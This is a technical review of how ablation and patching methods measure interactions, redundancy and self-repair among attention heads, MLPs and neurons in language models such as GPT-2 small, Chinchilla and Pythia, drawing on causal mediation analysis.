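A faithfulness score includes every interaction among the heads outside the circuit, so single-head scores can't predict it. A good score doesn't mean that these heads have no effect, since helpful and harmful effects may cancel. The score also doesn't measure how they behave after the circuit is removed, which matters to anyone who plans to remove a circuit rather than describe it.

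### Which heads interact with which

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the cross-interactions between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads that supply their signal. All 36 are negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so noising either head in a pair has less effect when the other is already noised. The largest is between L8H6 and L5H5. Their single effects of 1.214 and 1.082 add up to 2.296, but noising both should lower the logit difference by only 1.793.

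Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe this as a serial dependency and compare it with an AND circuit. The overlap between the effects of heads in a chain may be enough to explain it. In a linear model, the cross-interactions of L5H5 with the four S-inhibition heads would measure how much of its effect passes through each of them. They add up to −1.013, close in magnitude to L5H5's whole effect of 1.082. This match is only suggestive, because the sum counts paths through two S-inhibition heads twice and the real model isn't linear.

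The two negative name movers have positive cross-interactions with all four S-inhibition heads. Without L8H6, the harm from L10H7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, and the harm from L11H10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41. Without the name movers, L10H7 becomes helpful, with an effect of +0.27. Induction heads also have positive mediated interactions, but their relationship with the S-inhibition heads is the opposite.

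The backup name movers are the clearest case where mediated interaction fails to identify which other heads a head interacts with. If the backups duplicated the function of the three name movers, ablating those three should make each backup more important.

| Backup head | Mediated interaction | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated | Cross-interaction with the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
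| L10H10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| L10H6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| L10H2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| L11H9 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| L11H2 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |

The first three heads have clearly negative mediated interactions, but their effects hardly change when the name movers are removed. L11H2 has almost no mediated interaction, yet its effect changes from harming the answer to helping it. Ranking possible backup heads by their mediated interactions would therefore have put L10H10 first and L11H2 nearly last.

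*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating the name movers and backups together lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 1.30, although the effects of ablating the eleven heads individually add up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects. A few heads appear to produce most of the excess among the name movers and backups, since L11H2 alone accounts for more than half of the summed cross-interactions with the name movers.

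### The greater-than MLPs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one. They replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01. The outcome was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

Ablating MLP1 lowered this difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107 rather than 0.891, the sum of the separate effects, so the cross-interaction is +0.216.

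| Pair | Cross-interaction, mean ablation | Cross-interaction, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | 0.134 | 0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues, who described this circuit in 2023, found that each early MLP depends on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a pure chain would make every cross-interaction negative, and conclude that MLP2 partly duplicates what MLP1 and MLP3 do. This is convincing for MLP1 and MLP2, because little passes from one to the other. But MLP3 does depend on MLP2, so the positive interaction between them could instead mean that MLP3 counteracts part of MLP2's effect, as in the earlier linear example with +2.

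### Evidence from other models

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports overlap on a larger scale. In several models, the study separately ablated the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the larger community of heads to which they belong, and the whole community. It measured how much of each model's advantage on repeated text disappeared each time. Ablating the five heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this advantage, depending on the model. In the four models where these heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating them and of ablating the rest of the community added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

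Single neurons may behave more additively. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between neurons in late layers. For each of 16 prompts, the study compared the sum of the pair interactions with the part of the behaviour that single-neuron effects left unexplained. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, and the paper cites this as support for ranking neurons by their separate effects. However, the correlations could be low even if the interactions were large, and the test leaves out interactions among three or more neurons.

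As with single components, removing a set of components that can restore a behaviour does not necessarily destroy that behaviour. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a search of a 1.5-billion-parameter model found small sets of components whose clean activations restored the right answer in a corrupted run. Zero-ablating the same sets in the clean run gave a different result in all five cases, with gaps of 0.224 to 0.852.

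### Choosing a set of components

An invented example shows how selection methods go wrong when the aim is to find the components whose joint removal lowers the output most. A and B form a chain that contributes 3 points to the output, so noising either one removes all 3. C and D are redundant and together contribute 2 points, so noising only one of them has no effect. E contributes 1 point independently of the others.

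| Number to remove | Highest single effects | Greedy search | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B: 3 | A, E: 4 | A, E: 4 |
| 3 | A, B, E: 4 | A, E and any other: 4 | A, C, D: 5 |

Top-k selection, which takes the k components with the highest single effects, includes B even though B adds nothing once A is ablated. Greedy search avoids this by measuring all remaining components again after each choice. It still misses C and D, because neither has any effect until the other is ablated.

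Greedy search can also start from the full model and repeatedly remove the least important component. It may remove C first, after which D has an effect of 2 and is kept. The resulting circuit of A, B, D and E reproduces the output perfectly, but it omits C, which does the same job as D, and the choice between the two is arbitrary. Both members of the chain are now needed, because B needs a clean A to compute its value. Whether a component is superfluous therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a set to remove or a set to keep.

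Better searches require more computation. Selecting 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair if the heads are chosen by their individual effects, and 3,419 if they are chosen by greedy search. Trying every set of 26 would take about 3 × 10²⁸ runs.

Arora and colleagues train a ranking of components directly instead of scoring each component separately. At each training step, their method draws a random circuit size k and gives every component a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k. A component's weight sets the blend between the value it computes and its value on the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to preserve the model's behaviour. Because components act together during training, their interactions influence the ranking.

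The method ranks first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's public leaderboard for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A much higher score means that the circuits outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that lower the model's preference for the right answer, such as negative name movers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can far exceed 1, and add a measure based on accuracy. On that measure, their method is either the best or close behind integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients between the two prompts.

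A single ranking also requires each circuit to contain all the smaller ones. In the invented example, the best pair is A and E but the best triple is A, C and D, so no single ranking can give the best circuit at both sizes. This may matter little in practice, because Arora and colleagues found that two methods that train a separate circuit for each size still produced nearly nested circuits.

The simplest way to support a conclusion about a small group of components is usually to patch them all at the same time and report the joint effect beside the individual effects. This takes only one extra run per prompt pair and shows whether the sum of the individual effects is misleading.

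### Dividing a joint effect by order

Some questions seem to require dividing the joint effect among the components. One way is to change the components in a fixed order and credit each with the effect it adds. In the linear chain, this method credits the whole effect to whichever component is changed first and none to the other.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when one mediator affects another. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the example of heavy drinking, which may raise blood pressure through body mass and through GGT, an enzyme that indicates liver damage. If body mass also affects GGT, part of the effect passes through both, and a researcher can credit that part to either one. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* gives a decomposition that credits it to the first mediator, splitting the total effect into the direct effect, the effect through the first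 mediator, and the effect through the second but not the first.

Two ordered mediators create four paths from treatment to outcome: through neither, through each alone and through both. An analyst can switch the paths one at a time in 4! = 24 orders. Three ordered mediators create eight paths, which can be switched in 8! = 40,320 orders. If the paths interact, the order affects how much of the total effect is attributed to each path, and nothing in the data favours one order.

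*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* instead keeps the interaction between mediators as separate terms, which is closer to reporting the cross-interaction.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a component's contribution over all orders. Game theorists call the cross-interactions of such a game Harsanyi dividends, and each one divides equally among its members. For two components this gives

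Shapley value of A = effect of A + ½ × cross-interaction

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, and they are the same whether the researcher removes components from the intact set or restores them to the ablated one. For the greater-than task, the Shapley values are 0.482 for MLP1 and 0.625 for MLP2, which add up to the joint effect of 1.107.

This convenience hides the mechanism, because every component gets ½ in the linear chain, the redundant pair and the pair that works only together. For the indirect-object knockouts, the 118 outside heads get 1.44 − 1.26 = 0.18. This is the average of a benefit of 1.44 with the circuit intact and a harm of 1.08 without it, so it doesn't describe the heads' effect in either situation.

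Exact Shapley values are practical for small sets. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) use them to divide credit for a single attention head's score among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs. The score is how closely the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two answers, so it measures the head's direct contribution, not its effect on the model's final output. Most of the score came from the queries in name movers and from the keys in S-inhibition heads.

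*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines the value of a group of heads as the joint entropy of its attention patterns, which measures how varied they are. The reported dividends therefore describe statistical dependence between heads, not causal effects on the output. The formula for pairs also has the opposite sign to the general formula it is supposed to follow from. With the consistent sign, heads that share information with others would lose credit instead of gaining it. Pruning the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random pruning. This result supports using the score to choose which heads to prune, but not to measure interaction.

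### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single number with three. They start with a set of ablated components and measure how much restoring one of them improves the output, for every combination of the others that could already be intact. From these gains they define

- unique part = smallest gain in any combination
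- redundant part = gain when all the others are ablated − smallest gain
- synergistic part = largest gain − gain when all the others are ablated

The three parts add up to the largest gain, not to the component's share of the joint effect.

The main example is a three-input XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. Suppose all three bits are 1 on the clean input, and an ablated bit takes a random value. If any bit is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When all three bits are ablated and then restored one at a time, the average output stays at ½ after the first two are restored and rises to 1 after the third.

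All the single effects and pair interactions are then zero, and the whole effect of ½ comes from the three-way interaction. Aghilar and colleagues prove that one family of pair scores returns zero here. Another family averages a pair's interaction over the possible states of the third bit. The interaction is ½ if that bit is intact and 0 if it isn't, so the score is ¼ (or −¼ when the correct output is 0), which looks like an ordinary pair interaction. Aghilar and colleagues' own method gives each bit a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of ½.

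Aghilar and colleagues say that the pair scores fail on this particular example, but that this is not a general impossibility. The full decomposition handles the example because it includes a term for the triple, which the pair scores lack.

The result also depends on starting from the ablated state. Noising the same XOR from the clean state gives very different terms:

| Experiment | Each single effect | Each pair interaction | Triple interaction | Joint effect |
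|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring bits, ablated bits random | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Ablating bits, ablated bits random | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| Noising bits from 1 to 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 |

Ablating one bit at a time would find all three inputs to the XOR, while restoring one at a time would find none. The XOR is therefore a purely third-order interaction only in the first experiment.

### All subsets of ten heads

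Aghilar and colleagues then ran GPT-2 small with every combination of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit ablated, 1,024 in all. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three new names, and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. For each pair of heads, synergy is the largest positive interaction across all combinations of the other eight, and redundancy is the largest negative one, so a pair can have both.

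| Pair of roles | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The last row makes sense because duplicate-token and induction heads supply the same signal by different routes. Aghilar and colleagues also write that heads with the same role are mostly redundant with each other, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name-mover and S-inhibition heads.

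The first two rows agree with the negative cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because synergy when restoring heads appears as a negative cross-interaction when ablating them. But "synergy" here doesn't distinguish cooperation from a simple chain. In the linear chain, restoring either A or B does nothing while the other is ablated, so both count as fully synergistic. Induction heads feed S-inhibition heads, so their high score may come almost entirely from being in a chain.

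Aghilar and colleagues say that their method reveals heads that are nearly invisible to activation patching, including the name mover L10H0 and the previous-token head L4H11. But their single-head score restores one head while the other nine remain ablated, and a name mover can do little without the S-inhibition heads that direct its attention. Ordinary noising starts from the intact model and gives the two heads total indirect effects of 0.378 and 0.451, which place both among the top ten.

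In an extension to 26 heads, the negative name mover L10H7 has the largest redundant part, 3.068. Restoring it raises the logit difference by 1.052 when the others are ablated, but lowers it by 2.016 in the worst combination. The redundant part is the difference between these two changes. It is large because the head's effect changes sign, and it would be just as large if no other head could perform the same function.

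## When other components compensate for an ablation

A component can add a lot to the right answer's logit, yet removing it can have little effect because later components compensate. Research on this problem treats the component as the treatment and later layers as the mediators. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit, the indirect effect is what later components add or subtract in response, and an ordinary ablation measures the sum of the two.

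Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, the direct effect is 1, the indirect effect is −0.7 and the total effect is 0.3. Ablating the first component removes both the 1 and the −0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call the difference self-repair:

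self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Here it is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7, although no other component has taken over the lost function.

### Erasure and backup

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two toy models to show how an ablation can have no effect. In both, a component passes on its input of 1, and a later component adds its own output to the result. In the erasure model, that output always cancels whatever the first component wrote. In the backup model, it is zero unless the first component fails, in which case it equals the missing value.

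| | Later component, intact model | Output, intact model | Later component, after ablation | Output, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablation raises the later component's contribution by 1 in both erasure and backup, so measuring only this rise isn't enough to tell them apart. The difference is visible in the intact model, where the later component contributes −1 in erasure and 0 in backup.

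Denoising also distinguishes backup from erasure. With a corrupted input of 0, inserting the first component's clean value leaves the output at 0 in erasure but raises it to 1 in backup. Backup therefore has a pure indirect effect of 1, a total indirect effect of 0 and a mediated interaction of −1, like an OR circuit. Erasure is linear, so it has no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low noising scores of backup heads to negative interaction, which fits backup but not linear erasure.

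### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output at the last token with values from 15 other prompts. The outcome was the logit of the token with the highest probability in the intact model.

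In "The Hydra Effect" (2023), McGrath et al. expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers, it did less. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

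In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect predicted the compensation best for attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation across prompts. But almost all of the compensation for ablating this layer came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less, so the most regular part of the Hydra effect is closer to weaker erasure than to a new head taking over.

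Compensation doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The study found compensation in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might result from dropout.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour when ablating single heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relationship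 to the result of ablation.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. This model runs the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after them. If S is the size-dependent scale that divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ is the same scale afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

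Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Dividing by a smaller number has enlarged everything else in the stream, although no other component has changed its behaviour. The size of this increase depends on the metric, since the same rescaling would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5.

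Rushing and Nanda checked the scale for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere, the paper describes this figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they treat the average as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

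Another part of self-repair comes from a few neurons in later MLPs. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the right token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

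Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They suggest that part of it arises because several heads can perform the same task, and the first one to do so leaves a signal that the task is complete. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task. Part of their evidence is that the direct effect of one head in GPT-2 medium shrank when they added three times its output to its own input. However, previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired.

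### Layers that oppose each other without any ablation

If compensation is mostly erasure, opposition between components should be visible in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (NeurIPS 2025), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such opposition between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. They compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers and fell as low as −0.4. If two vectors have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels 20% of the first. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

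Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next to oppose it by multiplying the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The similarity between the next layer's output and the original contribution fell almost linearly as the factor increased, which means the opposition grew. When they removed the contribution, the similarity became positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was missing.

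The next layer opposes changes in only some directions. Patrawala and colleagues used a matrix to approximate the next layer's response to small changes, and examined the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's contribution was strongest. These directions together accounted for only a little over 15% of that contribution's variance. The next layer completely cancelled changes in many of them and increased changes in others by about half. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For the last three digits of "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million".

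These results concern whole vectors, not effects on the right answer, so they don't show how much of an ablation's effect the next layer would undo. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller argues that removing one component at a time systematically misses two kinds of cause. The first kind occurs in overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is enough to produce the effect. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken it. In a network, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political ones, and both might activate a third neuron that promotes country names. Suppose either input alone raises the third neuron's activation to 0.95 and both together raise it to 0.99. Ablating one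 input when both are active then lowers the activation by only 0.04.

The other case is preemption, where one cause acts and prevents a second from doing so, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can. Mueller gives backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples, and writes that single ablations would reveal the active cause but not its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, as it did in Chinchilla, because single ablations would reveal neither cause if it compensated fully.

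He also discusses a case from the philosopher Ned Hall that resembles erasure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, because the danger it poses and the ducking it prompts cancel out. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder.

One remedy is to measure an intermediate outcome. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature that seemed to have no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. For redundant causes, he recommends both ablating components where they are active and activating them where they are normally inactive, which is the same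 remedy as using both noising and denoising.

Mueller (2024) acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a network usually add to each other, so each has some measurable effect.

### Ablations on a common scale

An ablation with one replacement value gives a single before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether a compensating component switches on or changes gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the size of the intervention. Their scale runs from +1, the component's value on the clean prompt, to −1, its value on the corrupted one, with 0 halfway between. In the notation used so far, a replacement value v has the dose

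λ = (2v − M(a) − M(a′)) / (M(a) − M(a′))

Zero, mean and resample ablation are all points on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose which ones. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1.5, and a randomly drawn prompt gives it the value 1.2:

| Clean and corrupted values | Dose of zero ablation | Dose of mean ablation | Dose of resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
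| 2.2 and 1.8 | −10 | −2.5 | −4 |

The doses are larger in the second row because the prompts differ less. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose from mean ablation was close to 0 on average but reached 5.1 in absolute value on individual pairs. Resample ablation from a balanced set of prompts gave a dose of +1 or −1 with roughly equal probability, since the random prompt had either the same answer or the opposite one.

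The scale fits individual neurons best because each neuron's activation is a single number. An attention head's output is a vector, and the zero or mean vector that replaces it in an ablation will usually lie off the line between its clean and corrupted outputs.

### The nested intervention

Ahmad and colleagues had models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. The outcome was the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's tokens. They tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Swapping the core's activations between paired statements removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect.

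They then measured how a later unit's contribution changed with the core's dose, in three runs:

1. Run the model on one statement with the core set to dose λ, and record the outcome.
2. Run it on the partner statement with the core moved equally far towards the opposite value, and record the later unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with this activation inserted into the later unit, and record the outcome again.

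The first outcome minus the last is the unit's contribution at that dose, E(λ). It is a total indirect effect of the unit, measured in a model whose core the researcher has already altered. Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to it:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the part that does. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

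A linear example shows how a counterweight produces apparent repair. Suppose the core adds 2λ to the outcome and a later unit adds −0.5λ.

| Dose | Core adds | Counterweight adds | Outcome | Apparent self-repair | E(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, intact | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| +0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The compensating component follows the same rule in every row, but the amount of self-repair grows with the size of the intervention. Resample ablation mixes interventions of different sizes, so it would make the component's response look noisy even though the rule is fixed.

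In a fully linear model, γ is the negative of the cross-interaction between the core and the later unit. We would therefore expect the straight line from ordinary linear transmission, without any special repair mechanism.

### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues used the model's weights to choose the later units, selecting those whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The selection criterion affects this ratio, so it may not hold for other units.

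The strongest counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that promotes "wrong". A full swap of the core changed its contribution from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements and from −0.72 to +0.61 on false ones. The negative starting values mean that it already opposed the correct verdict in the intact model. Some counterweights in Mistral instead support the verdict overall, because their own contribution is larger than their opposition to the core.

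The figure of 68 is the number of units that respond to the core, whether or not their response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity separately by fitting lines at doses +1, 0 and −1, then running the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in the new results, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. But joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the new results about four times better than the fitted lines did, as measured by squared error relative to the measurement noise, and a quadratic curve about six times better. The response is smooth but only roughly linear. It levels off beyond −1, so the line is of little use for predicting the effects of ablations with large doses.

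Units whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as strongly with the unit's contribution in the intact model as with its slope.

A second test ran GPT-2 small on the names task with the two names swapped, using two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core. Seven of the ten later heads tested followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, which suppresses names that earlier heads predict, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Among the backup heads, L11H2 and L10H2 had the steepest slopes and also the largest cross-interactions with the name movers in the earlier knockouts. The other negative head, L11H10, had a curved response, but fixing L10H7 as well made it nearly straight. With the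 replacement rule from the main experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes, so the count depends partly on the method.

### What an uncontrolled dose does to a controlled effect

A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for both prompts, and the same value can be a different dose for every pair. Take the earlier model Y = r + 2m + 3rm, where r goes from 0 to 1, and fix m at 0 in two pairs:

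| Corrupted and clean values of m | Dose on the clean prompt | Controlled direct effect at m = 0 | Pure direct effect | Zero-ablation effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

For the first pair, zero is the mediator's corrupted value, so the controlled and natural quantities agree. For the second, zero is well outside the range between the mediator's values on the two prompts, and zero ablation gives twice the total indirect effect. The controlled direct effect of 1 is still correct as the effect of the prompt when the mediator is zero, but it is not the effect that remains when the mediator keeps its corrupted value.

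Fixing the dose instead gives m a different value for each pair. At a dose of 0, m is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, and the controlled direct effects are 2.5 and 3.25. A study can hold either the value of m or the dose constant across pairs, and its results are hard to compare with those of other studies unless it reports which one it held constant.

Moving the mediator further changes the output more, so an uncontrolled dose affects comparisons between ablations even without the product term 3rm. The dose affects controlled direct effects only if there is an interaction.

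### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues present counterweights as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely to exist. On their account, ablating a component weakens opposition that was already there, rather than recruiting a replacement. Much of the earlier evidence fits. The MLPs that responded to layer 23 in Chinchilla and the neurons in Pythia were both lowering the right token's logit before the ablation. The account also fits the nearly linear response that Patrawala and colleagues found when they rescaled a layer. It fits the change of sign when they removed the layer too, if the next layer makes its own contribution in the same direction.

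But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim of a single mechanism. The main experiments cover one task with one-word answers, where the same few neurons matter on every prompt. Rushing and Nanda found that in ordinary text the compensating neurons change from prompt to prompt, and a fixed slope on one task doesn't explain which neurons respond on which prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that a component with almost no connection to the core in the intact model might become active only after an ablation. This would be true backup, as in Mueller's account of preemption, and their results don't rule it out in other settings.

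The two papers also give very different figures for normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest units of three models, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures are compatible because they concern different interventions. Removing a component tends to shrink the residual stream, but replacing its value with the opposite one doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues recommend holding the final scale fixed in any study that deletes components.

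## Published estimates that depend on the definition

Several well-known findings about language models depend on one kind of indirect effect. Researchers have tried other kinds on the same or closely matching data for attention heads that mediate gender bias, for factual recall and for heads chosen to steer a model. We can only infer what another definition would change for the neurons in the gender-bias study, agreement neurons and function-vector heads.

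### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues (2020) took sentences such as "The nurse said that" and replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. They measured the probability of the pronoun that goes against the profession's stereotype, divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

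To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the nurse sentence with the neuron's value from the man sentence. With the man sentence as a and the nurse sentence as a′, this is denoising:

indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) / Y(a′) − 1

The result is Pearl's natural indirect effect, which is the pure one, divided by the baseline ratio.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". The mediators were the attention weights from the last word, not the heads' outputs. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. The sum is exact if and only if the pure and total indirect effects are equal, so they compared the two across all heads and sentences. A straight line predicting the total indirect effect from the pure one had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an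 R² of 0.78.

Noising would therefore have given almost the same average effects as denoising, and the study's conclusions about heads don't depend on which one is used. But the line leaves 22% of the variance unexplained, so the two effects can still differ for a particular head on a particular sentence.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.603 for gender bias in GPT-2 small. This doesn't contradict the slope of 1.04, because they patched the heads' outputs instead of their attention weights, and heads with tiny effects can lower a rank correlation. They credit the task to the 2020 study but don't specify which of its datasets they used. They probably used the profession sentences, since they discuss the close agreement on Winobias separately. The low correlation is still a reason to measure both effects in new work on gender bias.

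### Why the neurons' effects add up to so little

In this study, a neuron is one entry of the vector at the profession word, either in the embedding or after a layer. Patching all the neurons turns the nurse run into the man run, so their joint effect equals the total effect by definition. In GPT-2 small, the joint effect was 112.3, while the separate effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically.

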